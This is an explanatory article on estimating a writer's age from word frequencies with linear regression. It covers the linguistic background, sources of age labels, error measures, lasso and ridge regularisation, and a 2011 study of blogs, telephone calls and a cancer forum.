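# Predicting an author's age from text with linear regression, and the privacy and fairness risks

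## Estimating a writer's age from their words

Author age prediction means estimating a person's age from their writing. It is a kind of demographic inference, which means estimating attributes such as age, gender or country from data that does not include them. Linguists have compared the speech of different age groups for decades, and since the mid-2000s computer scientists have trained models to estimate age automatically. Marketers, police forces and social scientists have uses for such models, and some chatbots now estimate their users' ages. Even a model as simple as a weighted sum of word frequencies does much better than chance.

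Here are two short messages, both invented:

> omg that chem test was sooo bad lol, mom is gonna kill me

> We drove up on Saturday to see our granddaughter. The garden will have to wait until my knee is better.

Most readers would guess that the first writer is in high school and the second is over 55. Neither message gives an age, and either guess could be wrong. The first writer might be a 34-year-old who has gone back to college and lives with her mother, and the second might be a 42-year-old grandparent. In age prediction, a computer program estimates the writer's age from text, either as a number of years or as a band such as 13 to 17. Researchers usually give the program all the text they have from one person, because a single message contains few clues to age. *How Old Do You Think I Am?* (Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues, 2013) compared people with a program at guessing Twitter users'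 ages from their tweets. The program did better, though both had trouble with older users.

### Why language varies with age

Bigham's *Emerging Adulthood in Sociolinguistics* quotes the linguist Penelope Eckert's description of age as "a stage, a condition, a place in history". A 16-year-old and a 60-year-old differ in how long they have lived, when they were born, and how they spend their days. Each of these differences can show in their language.

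Some changes in people's language may come with getting older, regardless of the century they live in. To look for such changes, the psychologists James Pennebaker and Lori Stone pooled data from many earlier studies in 2003 and ran the texts through a program that counts words by category. *Author Age Prediction from Text using Linear Regression* (Nguyen, Smith and Rosé, 2011) summarises their findings. Older people used more positive and fewer negative emotion words, more future tense and less past tense, and fewer references to themselves. Their language also showed signs of more complex thinking. Most people would expect the opposite result for tense.

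Barbieri (2008), in *Patterns of age-based linguistic variation in American English*, studied casual conversation instead. Barbieri compared two samples of about 200,000 words, one from speakers aged 15 to 25 and one from speakers aged 35 to 60, using a statistical procedure to find the words whose frequencies differed most. The younger speakers used far more slang and swear words, more intensifiers, and more "I" and "you". The older speakers used more modal verbs, such as "should" and "might". Barbieri attributes these differences to young people showing their feelings and attitudes more openly when they talk.

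A comparison like Barbieri's cannot show whether the young speakers would grow out of these habits or keep them for life, which would make the difference generational. Linguists have often assumed that speakers keep their habits, treating older speakers as a record of how the language sounded when they were young. *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon* (Kamath, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption for the meanings of words, using 7.9 million speeches from the US Congress between 1873 and 2010. The study tracked 163 senses of 81 words, such as the shift of "article" from a physical object to a piece in a newspaper, and estimated how far a speaker's age delayed the adoption of a new sense. On its scale, 0 means that everyone changes together in the same calendar year, and 1 means that a speaker twenty years older than a colleague uses words as people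 of the colleague's age did twenty years earlier. The average was 0.13, so a speaker twenty years older than a colleague lags by about two and a half years.

That effect is small, which is consistent with other evidence. In the word-association experiments of *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change* (2025), every age group's answers best matched usage from the most recent decade. However, members of Congress are an unusual sample, and they were giving formal speeches. The result does not rule out strong generational differences in teenage slang, and McGill University's *Analysis of more than a century's worth of political speeches challenges theory* (2025) reports that study co-author Morgan Sonderegger left that question open.

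Writers' language also varies with their life stage, such as being at school, working or raising children. In *Computational Sociolinguistics*, a survey of the field, Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues (2015) report that adolescents use the most non-standard language, because peer pressure not to conform to society's conventions is strongest at that age. Adults move towards standard language because they want to be taken seriously at work. On this account, life stage matters more than age itself, so a 20-year-old with a job and a baby may write more like a 30-year-old than like a student of the same age.

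In texts from a single year, the effects of ageing, generation and life stage are mixed together. A model can predict age in that year without separating them, but its predictions may be wrong years later. Suppose a model learned in 2004 that a certain slang word indicates a 15-year-old writer. If that generation kept using the word as it aged, by 2026 the word would indicate a writer of about 37. If teenagers of every generation pick it up and later drop it, it would still indicate a 15-year-old.

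### Content and style

Content cues are what a person writes about, and style cues are how they write it. In the invented messages above, the chemistry test and the granddaughter are content cues, while the stretched "sooo", the "lol" and the missing capital letter are style cues.

Both content and style carry information about age, as Argamon, Koppel and colleagues found in *Mining the Blogosphere*, a study of more than 140 million words of blogs. *Aged to Perfection* (Tang, 2025) gives examples of content from recorded British conversation: children stand out for "mummy" and "chocolate", working-age adults for "email" and "business", and the over-55s for "church", "television" and "hospital". The survey by Nguyen and colleagues collects findings on style, most of them for English. Younger people stretch words, leave the apostrophe out of "dont", write shorter sentences and use more emoticons.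 Older people use more prepositions and articles, and say "we" more often.

Content cues are easy to understand, but they depend on the subject. Someone writing about a football match may never mention school or grandchildren. Style cues seem more robust, since nobody can write without pronouns and punctuation, but people change their style to suit the reader. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) uses three handwritten answers to an extra-credit exam question about happiness, by students aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer begins, "Happiness is a concept that has numerous interpretations depending on the person," while the 45-year-old's is mostly about season tickets for ice hockey.

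Lee asked six large language models, the general text models behind chatbots, to match the answers to the ages. Three of them attributed the teenager's answer to one of the adults in more than 80 percent of trials, while the best model did so in 3 of 36 trials. Lee chose these texts because they go against the stereotype, so the study doesn't show how common the mistake is, but it does show how it happens. When a teenager writes formally for a teacher, the text has the same features that elsewhere go with adulthood.

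### Where the ages come from

To learn how words relate to age, a model needs texts by writers whose ages are known. The recorded age is called the label. Nearly all labels come from what people have said about themselves, and each way of collecting them has its own faults.

Profiles are the easiest source of writers' ages. Burger and Henderson (2006), in *An Exploration of Observable Features Related to Blogger Age*, sampled 87,883 bloggers and found a full date of birth for 47,605 of them. Some had presumably lied. The sample also contained a cluster of bloggers aged about five, whose parents had probably written the posts or supervised the child. Burger and Henderson hoped that honest answers would outweigh the false ones, but they had no good reference data to check this. On other platforms, usable ages are scarce. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues cites a figure of 0.75 percent of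 Twitter users. People who give their age may also differ from those who don't.

Surveys and recruited studies ask participants their age. This gives the researcher more control, but participants can still misstate their age, and people who volunteer their writing for research may differ from those who do not.

In manual annotation, a person reads the posts and works out the author's age. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé did this for about 200 members of a breast cancer forum, where people often mention their age when they describe their treatment. If a woman writes in 2010 that she was diagnosed two years ago, at 38, she was born in about 1970. Such estimates can easily be off by a year. A worse problem arises when the posts contain no such statement and the annotator relies on an impression. The label may then reflect the annotator's stereotype of how people of different ages write, and the model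 will learn that stereotype. *ReportAGE* (2021) automates the search for explicit statements of age on Twitter. The main difficulty is distinguishing tweets that give the user's own age from those that only mention an age, such as a message about a son's twelfth birthday.

Age also changes as a person keeps writing, so a forum member who posts for eight years needs eight age labels. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé therefore split each person's posts by year. Burger and Henderson avoided the problem by recording year of birth.

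### The blog corpus and its three age groups

The best-known early data set came from Jonathan Schler, Moshe Koppel, Shlomo Argamon and James Pennebaker, who published *Effects of Age and Gender on Blogging* in 2006. They had collected blogs from blogger.com in August 2004, with the ages that the bloggers gave in their profiles. *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, the page from which they distribute the data, lists 19,320 bloggers and 681,288 posts, or roughly 7,250 words per person. There are 8,240 bloggers aged 13 to 17, 8,086 aged 23 to 27, and 2,994 in their thirties and above, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. (The page gives the oldest group as 33 to 47, the 2006 paper as 33 to 42.)

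Schler and his co-authors left bloggers aged 18 to 22 and 28 to 32 out of the corpus, which makes the age groups easier to tell apart. Their model learned a weight for each of a large set of style features and content words, and it put about 76 percent of the bloggers in the right group. Labeling every blogger a teenager would have been right about 43 percent of the time.

This was an impressive result for 2006, but the gaps in the corpus's age range made the task easier. In the same year, Burger and Henderson tried to separate bloggers under 18 from the rest without leaving out any ages. Their best classifier cut the error by only a few percent compared with always guessing "18 or over". They had far less text, usually one post per blogger, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, most of their bloggers were between 14 and 24, so many were close to the cutoff of 18. The 18- to 22-year-olds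 missing from the blog corpus are hard to distinguish from bloggers just under 18.

### Bands or years

Most of the early studies sorted writers into age bands (classification) instead of predicting an age in years (regression), which throws information away. In the blog corpus, a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old count as the same, and mistaking a teenager for a 25-year-old counts as no worse an error than mistaking one for a 40-year-old. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues list experiments that split writers into two groups at age 18, 30 or 40, and note that performance rises when the groups are further apart in age. A researcher can therefore raise a score by redrawing the bands, without improving the model.

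Tang's study of British conversation sorted speakers aged 2 to 91 into five age bands. The best model placed 73 percent of them correctly, whereas always choosing the largest band would have scored about 40 percent. The mistakes clustered at the boundaries between bands. A plot of the speakers' vocabulary showed a smooth gradient from youngest to oldest, with no visible breaks. If language changes gradually with age, a 35-year-old and a 36-year-old will sound alike, so a boundary between them will produce errors.

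Regression predicts age as a number, so it needs no boundaries between age bands. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé were, as far as they knew, the first to publish a regression model that predicts age from the words of a text. But regression treats every one-year difference as equal, although it is easier to tell a 15-year-old from a 20-year-old than a 40-year-old from a 45-year-old. Bands are also more useful for some purposes. A website operator with a legal duty towards minors needs to know whether a user is under 18, but has little need to know whether an adult is 41 or 46.

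### Measuring the error

A regression model is almost never exactly right, so the useful question is how far off it tends to be. Take five invented people:

| Person | True age | Predicted age | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| Ben | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| Carla | 28 | 36 | 8 |
| David | 39 | 31 | 8 |
| Erik | 55 | 43 | 12 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the last column, which is 37 divided by 5, or 7.4 years. Whether that is good depends on how hard the ages are to guess, so we compare it with the mean baseline, which ignores the texts and guesses the average age every time. The average age of the five writers is 32, so the baseline is off by 16, 10, 4, 7 and 23 years, an average of 12.0. In a real test, the average age would come from the texts used for training. A model that cannot beat this baseline has learned nothing useful, and the model in the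 table beats it by 4.6 years.

Correlation, written r, measures how closely the predicted and true ages rise and fall together. It runs from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The calculation multiplies each person's difference from the average true age, 32, by their prediction's difference from the average prediction, 31. Ana's product is (16 - 32) × (24 - 31) = 112, and the five products add up to 468. The squared differences add up to 950 for the true ages and 318 for the predictions, so r = 468 / √(950 × 318) = 0.85. Its square, 0.73, is the share of the variance in true age that the predictions can account for.

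The two measures can disagree badly. If we add 20 years to every prediction in the table, Ana comes out at 44 and Erik at 63. The order and spacing of the predictions stay the same, so r is still 0.85, but the MAE rises to 19.0 years, far worse than answering "32" every time. MAE can also mislead when people are close in age. For five people aged 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34, the mean baseline is off by only 1.2 years on average, so a model with an MAE of 3 years does worse than the baseline, even though that MAE would be excellent for the general population. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé found both effects in real data and recommended reporting the two measures together.

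## How a linear regression turns word frequencies into an age

A regression model takes numbers as input, so a program first converts a person's writing into word frequencies. It counts each word in all the text it has from that person and divides the counts by the length of the text. It then multiplies each frequency by a weight learned from writers of known age. The predicted age is the sum of these products plus a constant.

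### From texts to frequencies

The first step is to pool each person's texts. Hong, Mattmann and Ramirez (2016), in *Ensemble Maximum Entropy Classification and Linear Regression for Author Age Prediction*, merged all of a blogger's posts into one text before training their model. Sap, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media*, included only Facebook users who had written at least 1,000 words of status updates.

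A program that splits text into words at every punctuation mark will break ":-)" into pieces and lose a useful cue, so Sap and colleagues used a splitter designed for social media, which handles emoticons and hashtags. Many researchers also clean the text first. Gentzkow, Kelly and Taddy (2019) describe the usual steps in *Text as Data*, an introduction for economists: strip out punctuation, drop very common words such as "the" and "and", and reduce related words to a common stem. Much of this cleaning harms age prediction, because common words and odd spellings are style cues. Hong and colleagues gave up stemming for that reason, although they still removed 319 common words.

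Counting discards the order of the words, which is why this representation is called a "bag of words". As a result, "I like my school" and "it was, like, a school" each add one to the count for "like", although only the second use is typical of young speakers. But counting makes the problem manageable. There are 1,000³⁰ possible thirty-word messages made from the thousand most common English words, a number that Gentzkow and colleagues compare to the number of atoms in the universe. Counts reduce each message to a thousand numbers, most of them zero.

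Finally, the program divides each word's count by the total number of words the author wrote, because someone who has written 50,000 words will usually have used "school" more often than someone who has written 2,000, whatever their ages. The examples below give frequencies as uses per 1,000 words.

### Words, grammar and categories

Each of these numbers is a feature, and most features in a typical model are the frequencies of single words. In Nguyen, Smith and Rosé's 2011 study, 56,440 of the 61,416 features were single words.

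Another 4,656 features were style cues based on grammar. Software labelled each word with its part of speech, such as noun, verb or determiner, then counted the labels and the pairs of neighbouring labels. For example, "I think" and "we know" both count as a personal pronoun followed by a present-tense verb.

Most of the rest came from LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), the program that Pennebaker and Stone used in their study of ageing. LIWC has a list of words for each category and reports the percentage of a text's words that are on each list. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive emotion words scores 5.0 percent. A category combines words that are too rare to be informative alone. For example, "because" and "hence" both count towards causation. But the lists are crude. "Mad" counts as an anger word even in "he's mad for her", and "celebrate"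 counts towards both positive emotion and achievement. *How It Works* advises some scepticism about any text of fewer than 25 to 50 words.

Elaborate features may not add much. Tang tried several sets of features on British conversation and got the best results from basic text features.

### The weighted sum

With m features, the model is

predicted age = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

where x₁ is the frequency of the first feature, w₁ is its weight, and b is the intercept. A positive weight raises the predicted age and a negative weight lowers it. The table applies a model with an intercept of 30 and four words to three writers. All the numbers are invented.

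| Word | Weight, in years per use in 1,000 words | Writer A's uses | Writer B's uses | Teacher's uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| like | -0.5 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| school | -1.5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| well | +0.8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| grandchildren | +6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Predicted age** | | **21.8** | **39.0** | **20.6** |

For writer A, the sum is 30 - 6 - 3 + 0.8 = 21.8. For writer B, it is 30 - 1 + 4 + 6 = 39.

The third writer is a 28-year-old teacher, and the model predicts an age that is more than seven years too low. She writes about school because she works in one, but the word "school" lowers her predicted age by nine years. A real model uses thousands of other words, and some of them, such as "students" or "grading", might correct the error, but only if the training data included enough teachers.

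### Fitting the weights

The usual way to find the weights is least squares. For each writer in the training data, the program squares the difference between the true age y and the predicted age ŷ. It then chooses the intercept and weights that make the total as small as possible:

minimise Σ (y - ŷ)²

Squaring makes large errors expensive. One error of 10 years costs as much as a hundred errors of one year.

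Suppose the training data consist of four writers aged 21, 28, 32 and 39, who use "like" 9, 7, 3 and 1 times per 1,000 words. With "like" as the only feature, the best line is

predicted age = 40 - 2 × (uses of "like")

This line predicts ages of 22, 26, 34 and 38. The errors are 1, 2, 2 and 1 years, so their squares add up to 10. Every other line gives a larger total. The intercept of 40 is the prediction for someone who never writes "like", not the average age of the four writers, which is 30.

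Real models often have more features than training texts. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé had 61,416 features but only 2,330 training texts from the breast cancer forum. With so many weights to adjust, least squares can usually reproduce every age in the training data exactly, but it does so by fitting coincidences. If only one person in the data mentions a trombone, and she is 51, the weight of "trombone" can be set to cancel whatever error the other words leave in her predicted age. The model will then make the same adjustment for anyone else who mentions a trombone, even a 15-year-old.

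Least squares may also have no unique solution when features outnumber observations, as Penn State's *Regression Shrinkage Methods* points out. Many different sets of weights then fit the training data equally well but predict different ages for new writers.

Dropping rare words helps a little. Sap and colleagues kept only words that at least 1 percent of their users had written, and Hong and colleagues required a feature to occur in at least five texts. That still leaves thousands of features, so researchers also change the quantity that the fit minimises.

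### Lasso and ridge

Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the squared errors. The two common forms are

ridge: minimise Σ (y - ŷ)² + λ (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₘ²)

lasso: minimise Σ (y - ŷ)² + λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty, which doesn't apply to the intercept. A word now gets a weight only if that weight reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so a word that helps with only one writer gets little or no weight.

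In the example with four writers, the weight of "like" changes as follows:

| λ | Weight with ridge | Weight with lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -2.00 | -2.00 |
| 40 | -1.00 | -1.50 |
| 160 | -0.40 | 0 |
| 1,000 | -0.08 | 0 |

Lasso sets the weight to exactly zero once λ reaches 160, while ridge only keeps shrinking it, because they penalize very small weights differently. A weight of 0.01 adds a penalty of 0.01λ under lasso but only 0.0001λ under ridge. The ridge penalty is so small near zero that any word that reduces the error at all keeps some weight. The lasso penalty grows at a constant rate from zero, so a word gets no weight if it reduces the error more slowly than the penalty grows.

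Tibshirani (1996) introduced the lasso in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* and used a picture to explain why it sets some weights to zero. With two weights plotted on two axes, limiting the sum of their absolute values restricts them to a diamond. Its corners lie on the axes, where one of the weights is zero, and the best permitted pair is often at a corner. Ridge limits the sum of squares instead, which gives a circle with no corners.

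The choice between lasso and ridge depends on the researcher's goal. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé used lasso because a model with a few hundred non-zero weights is easier to interpret than one with tens of thousands. Sap and colleagues compared several methods on their training data and chose ridge for age. For gender they used a classifier with the lasso penalty, which had the added benefit of shortening the word list.

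Both penalties depend on the units of the features. "Grandchildren" is a rare word, so it affects the predicted age noticeably only if its weight is large, and both penalties increase with the size of the weights. Tibshirani therefore rescales all features to the same spread before fitting.

We cannot use the training data to choose the best λ, since a penalty of zero always fits them most closely. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé instead chose it on a development set, a group of texts kept out of the training data, and kept a third group for the final test. They put all of a forum member's texts in the same group. Otherwise a model could have done well on the test by learning a woman's writing habits from her texts in the training data.

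When data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation to choose the penalty. In Tibshirani's version, the program divides the data into five parts, fits the model on four and measures its error on the fifth, repeating this until it has tested the model on every part. It tries a range of penalties this way and keeps the one with the lowest error. Researchers can also choose the kind of penalty this way. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026), which predicts how long people take to read each word, treats lasso, ridge and no penalty as options to tune.

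If the penalty is far too strong, every weight approaches zero and the model predicts the average age of the training data for everyone, as the mean baseline does. Small weights can also have other causes. Hong and colleagues tried six penalties, from 0.5 down to about 0.016, but their predictions stayed close to the intercept. They attributed this to the uneven spread of ages in their data.

### A fitted model is a list of words

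After fitting, the training texts are no longer needed. If all the features are word frequencies, the model is a list of words with a weight for each, plus the intercept. Social scientists have long scored texts with weighted lexicons, multiplying each word's share of the text by its weight and adding up the results. Sap and colleagues write out both formulas to show that a linear regression makes the same calculation and then adds the intercept.

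Researchers can therefore share a model without sharing the texts behind it. The Facebook messages that Sap and colleagues used are private, but their age and gender lexica are public. The age lexicon's predictions correlated with true age at 0.83 on a random sample of Facebook users. The World Well-Being Project's download page, *Lexica*, explains how to apply the lexica in a few lines, and a social scientist needs only a program that can count words to do so.

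A developer outside the group, who goes by phughesmcr, turned the age lexicon into a small JavaScript package, *predictAge*, which can show how much each word contributed to a prediction. In the sample output, "magnificent" has a weight of -192. The weight is multiplied by the word's share of the whole text, so one use per 1,000 words lowers the predicted age by 0.19 years. The sample text, which the arithmetic implies was 138 words long, uses the word once, and this lowers the predicted age by 1.4 years.

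If someone reusing a lexicon forgets the intercept, the predicted age of writer A in the table above falls from 21.8 to -8.2. Words missing from the lexicon contribute nothing, so a text with no listed words gets the intercept as its predicted age. A word spelled differently from the listed form is also missed. The published weights are for American English, and phughesmcr added a setting for British texts. A model that includes grammar features is harder to reuse because it also needs the software that labels the parts of speech.

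### What a weight means

A weight describes a pattern in the training data and does not identify a cause. If the teacher stopped writing "school", her predicted age would rise by nine years, although her actual age would still be 28. Gentzkow and colleagues note that most work on text aims at prediction, where it doesn't matter why a word is informative as long as it is.

A weight also depends on which other features are in the model. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé included a feature that is 1 for men and 0 for women, and it received a negative weight. Men tend to sound older than they are, so the model subtracts a few months or years to compensate. The negative weight does not show that the men in their data were younger.

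Words that occur together cause a further problem. Suppose that "grandson" and "granddaughter" always appear equally often, and that each use of the pair should add 6 years to the predicted age. Weights of 6 and 0 give the same predictions as 3 and 3, or as 10 and -4, so plain least squares cannot determine which weights are right. The University of Helsinki's *HDS6 penalized regression* describes how, in real data, a large positive weight on one variable cancels a large negative weight on a related one, and neither weight is reliable.

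Under ridge, the penalties for the three pairs of weights are 36λ, 18λ and 116λ, so ridge favors the second pair, which splits the weight equally between the words. Under lasso, the penalty is 6λ for both of the first two pairs, and which word gets the weight can depend on small accidents in the data. In a house-price example from Cameron's *Machine Learning in Economics* (2019), lasso models fitted to ten subsamples of the same data selected different variables from the 150 available. A weight of zero therefore doesn't show that a word is unrelated to age, since a similar word may have taken its place.

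Still, fitting all the words together is better than weighting each one separately. Sap and colleagues give the example of someone who often writes "hair" and so is likely to write "brushing", "style" and "cut". Weighting these words separately would count largely the same evidence four times.

### Where a straight line fails

A linear model changes the predicted age by the same amount for each extra use of a word, but the uses often don't provide equal evidence of age. Someone who mentions grandchildren once is almost certainly a grandparent, so a second and third mention add little evidence. The model in the table would still add 6 years for each mention, or 18 years for all three.

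Linear regression has more trouble with words whose use peaks in the middle of the age range. Sap and colleagues mention "fiance", which people use most in their twenties. Suppose three writers are 15, 27 and 39, and only the 27-year-old uses the word. Least squares with this one feature gives "fiance" a weight of exactly zero, even though the word perfectly identifies the 27-year-old. The word should raise the prediction for someone who otherwise looks 15 and lower it for someone who otherwise looks 39, and a single weight cannot do both. A classifier with age bands can avoid this by giving "fiance" a positive weight for the twenties and a negative weight for the bands on either side.

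People's language also changes much faster in their teens than in their forties, as Nguyen explained in TIME's *Niiiiiiiiice* (2013). If use of a word falls steeply during the teens and then levels off, no single number of years per use will fit both teenagers and adults.

The formula also doesn't keep the predicted age within a human lifespan. Consider the message "School starts again on Monday and I feel like crying." It has ten words, so "school" and "like" each have a frequency of 100 per 1,000 words. With the invented weights, the predicted age is 30 - 150 - 50 = -170. Pooling a person's texts makes such extremes much rarer but does not rule them out. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé plotted their predictions on an age axis that began at -20. A program can replace any prediction below 13 with 13, but this hides the error without improving the model.

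The models still work well, with a correlation of 0.83. The use of many words rises or falls fairly steadily with age, and because the model adds up thousands of words, the errors from the others partly cancel. Sap and colleagues knew that some words did not fit a straight line, but accepted this because a linear model was accurate enough and could be published as a list.

### Shared and separate weights

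The same word can indicate an older author in one kind of text and a younger author in another. In the 2011 study, "well" was a sign of an older speaker in telephone calls but a weak sign of a younger writer in blogs. A single model for both has to use one compromise weight for the word, while separate models cannot learn from each other's data.

Nguyen, Smith and Rosé solved this with a trick from Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*. The trick changes the features and leaves the fitting method alone. Each feature gets one shared copy and one copy for each corpus. With blogs, telephone calls and a cancer forum, that makes four copies of every word. If a blogger uses "well" at frequency x, the four copies take these values, in the order shared, blogs, calls, forum:

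(x, x, 0, 0)

For a member of the cancer forum, the features are (x, 0, 0, x). A word's total weight for a blogger is therefore its shared weight plus its blog weight. If "well" had a shared weight of +0.5, a blog weight of -0.6 and a telephone weight of +1.1, each use would lower a blogger's predicted age by 0.1 years and raise a caller's by 1.6.

The penalty makes the copies useful. Suppose "like" should have a weight of -0.5 in all three corpora. Under lasso, one shared weight of -0.5 adds 0.5λ to the penalty, while three separate weights would add 1.5λ, so the fit uses the shared copy. If a word matters only in the cancer forum, using just the forum copy adds the least to the penalty. The fit therefore separates general signs of age from local ones without anyone classifying them in advance. In the 2011 study, lasso left 510 of the 61,416 shared copies with a non-zero weight.

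Daumé tested the method on tasks such as labelling parts of speech, where he had plenty of newspaper text but little of the kind he wanted to label. On abstracts of medical papers, a model trained only on newspapers mislabelled 12.0 percent of words. The error was 5.4 percent when he pooled the two sources, 4.2 percent when he used only the few medical texts, and 3.6 percent with copied features. The method did poorly on eight sections of a single corpus, and Daumé suspects that they were too similar to the other data to need their own weights. Blogs, telephone calls and a cancer forum differ from one another much more than those sections do.

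The method needs writers of known age from every corpus. A new source, such as work emails, has no separate weights, so predictions for it have to rely on the shared ones.

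## The 2011 study of blogs, telephone calls and a cancer forum

Nguyen, Smith and Rosé tried this method on three very different collections of texts from the same decade. Most earlier studies had used only one kind of text each, with their own age bands, so it was hard to tell whether a model that worked on blogs would work on other kinds of text. The earlier age regressions the researchers knew of had used voice recordings instead of words. One, from 2009, was off by about 10 years on average.

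### The three corpora

| | Blogs | Telephone calls | Cancer forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | up to August 2004 | December 2002 to late 2003 | October 2002 to January 2011 |
| Training texts | 9,660 | 5,957 | 2,330 |
| Test texts | 4,830 | 2,980 | 797 |
| Average tokens per training text | 13,042 | 3,409 | 22,719 |
| Ages | mostly young | most evenly spread | mostly older |

A token is a word or a punctuation mark. Each text contains everything one blogger posted, one caller said, or one forum member posted in a year. The youngest person in the data was 13 and the oldest was 88.

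The blogs are the 2004 corpus described earlier, with the same gaps in age range. The token count per person is nearly twice the 7,250 words reported in *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, and counting punctuation as tokens probably explains only part of the difference.

The calls come from the Fisher corpus, which was built to improve speech recognition. *The Fisher Corpus* (Cieri, Miller and Walker, 2004) describes an automated operator that phoned paid volunteers, connected two people, usually strangers, and gave them a topic to discuss for up to ten minutes. Most people took part in one to three calls. Callers could not choose their subject as bloggers do, and they spoke more formally than they would have with friends. Of the volunteers, 38 percent were aged 16 to 29, 45 percent were 30 to 49, and 17 percent were over 50. The 2011 paper describes the corpus as about equally male and female,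 but the catalogue entry, *Fisher English Training Speech Part 1 Transcripts* (Cieri, Graff and colleagues, 2004), lists 6,813 women and 5,104 men.

The forum data cover 1,997 members of a breast cancer site, all of whom the researchers assumed to be women. Few members gave their age in their profile. When the researchers worked out more ages by hand, they chose people of less common ages. This widened the age range, but it also concentrated the least certain labels at the ages with the fewest other examples.

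### Four models and their errors

The researchers fitted four versions of a lasso regression:

- Separate models, one for each corpus.
- A joint model with shared weights and extra weights for each corpus.
- The joint model with the extra weights deleted, so that only the shared weights and the intercept remain.
- Retrained models, which use only the features that had a shared weight in the joint model, but learn new weights and a new intercept for each corpus.

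The table gives the results on the test texts, with MAE in years. All rows use the full set of features except the last, which uses single words.

| Model | Blogs: r | Blogs: MAE | Calls: r | Calls: MAE | Forum: r | Forum: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.699 | 4.14 | 0.731 | 6.93 | 0.462 | 6.94 |
| Joint | 0.696 | 4.23 | 0.742 | 6.84 | 0.535 | 6.55 |
| Shared weights only | 0.625 | 5.30 | 0.650 | 11.98 | 0.459 | 17.47 |
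| Retrained | 0.629 | 4.63 | 0.651 | 7.86 | 0.490 | 6.88 |
| Joint, single words | 0.694 | 4.23 | 0.723 | 7.07 | 0.530 | 6.54 |

The correlation is highest on the calls, at 0.742, so the model accounts for 55 percent of the variance in the callers' ages. The error is lowest on the blogs, at 4.1 years.

The paper doesn't report the error from always guessing the average age, so these errors are hard to judge. If everyone is placed in the middle of their published age group, that guess would be off by roughly 6 to 7 years for the blogs and 10 or 11 years for the calls. The models are clearly better than that, but they have much less of an advantage on the forum. A model that used only grammar features had a correlation of 0.150 there, which is close to guessing, and its error was 7.70 years. The best forum model's error was only 1.2 years lower.

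Joint training helped most on the forum, which had the fewest training texts, perhaps because a small corpus gains the most from the other corpora's data. It made little difference on the calls, and on the blogs the joint model did slightly worse than a separate one. The retrained forum model also did slightly better than the separate one, although it could choose from far fewer features. The researchers suggest that the shorter list of features prevented overfitting.

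Single words predicted age almost as well as the full feature set, and on the forum their error was 0.01 years lower. One reason is that single words include much of a writer's style, such as pronouns, articles and slang. Another is that style and content overlap. When Argamon and colleagues sorted the same bloggers into three age groups, function words such as "the" and "of" gave 69.4 percent accuracy, the words most informative about age gave 76.2 percent, and both together gave only 77.4 percent.

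Words can indicate a speaker's age about as well as the sound of the voice. In *Neural Regression Trees*, Memon, Zhao and colleagues (2018) estimated age from the audio of the Fisher calls, with errors of 7.20 years for men and 6.81 for women. The error from the transcripts was 6.84 years for men and women together. The comparison is inexact because the 2018 study divided the speakers differently and used one-minute segments of the recordings, while the text model used everything a caller said.

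### Why the intercept matters so much

Without the weights specific to the calls, the correlation on the calls falls from 0.742 to 0.650, so some of the evidence of age in telephone conversation is specific to that medium. The error grows far more, from 6.84 to 11.98 years, which is probably worse than guessing the average age every time. Retraining cuts the error to 7.86 years but barely changes the correlation, which is 0.651. On the forum, retraining cuts the error from 17.47 to 6.88 years, but the correlation rises only from 0.459 to 0.490.

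Retraining mainly removed a constant error, which affects the MAE but not r. Much of that error came from the intercept, which was 22.45 in the model trained only on blogs and 46.11 in the model trained only on the forum. The joint model has a single intercept of 24.87, close to the figure for blogs, which made up more than half of the training texts. Its predictions for forum members therefore start about 21 years lower than those of the forum-only model, and with the forum-specific weights deleted, little remains to make up the difference.

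The full joint model has the same low intercept, yet its error on the forum is only 6.55 years. Its forum-specific weights must therefore raise the predicted ages. The largest are for determiners (words such as "the" and "a"), nouns, and modal verbs followed by another verb. Every member uses these constantly, so a positive weight on them raises everyone's predicted age, much as a higher intercept would. Some weights that seem to show how older people use grammar may just reflect that forum members are older than bloggers.

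When someone applies a published model to a new source, the predictions may put writers in roughly the right order by age but still be more than ten years too low. Shifting the predictions to match the new writers' average age would remove much of the error, but if that average is unknown, there is no simple way to find the right shift from the text alone.

Even this test was easier than applying the model to text from a new source. The researchers trained the shared weights on all three corpora, so the model had already learned from blogs, calls and forum posts before they deleted anything. They did not train on two corpora and test on the third.

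### Why pooling raises the correlation

When the researchers combined the joint model's test predictions from all three corpora, the correlation was 0.830, higher than in any single corpus. The predictions themselves were unchanged, so the higher correlation does not mean they were more accurate. The combined MAE was 5.345 years, the average of the three corpora's MAEs weighted by the number of texts.

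An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model predicts ages of 16 and 14 for two bloggers aged 14 and 16, and ages of 52 and 50 for two forum members aged 50 and 52. Each pair is in the wrong order, so r is -1 within each pair. For all four people together, r is 0.99, because the age gap between the pairs is much larger than the errors. The MAE is 2 years for each pair and for all four people together.

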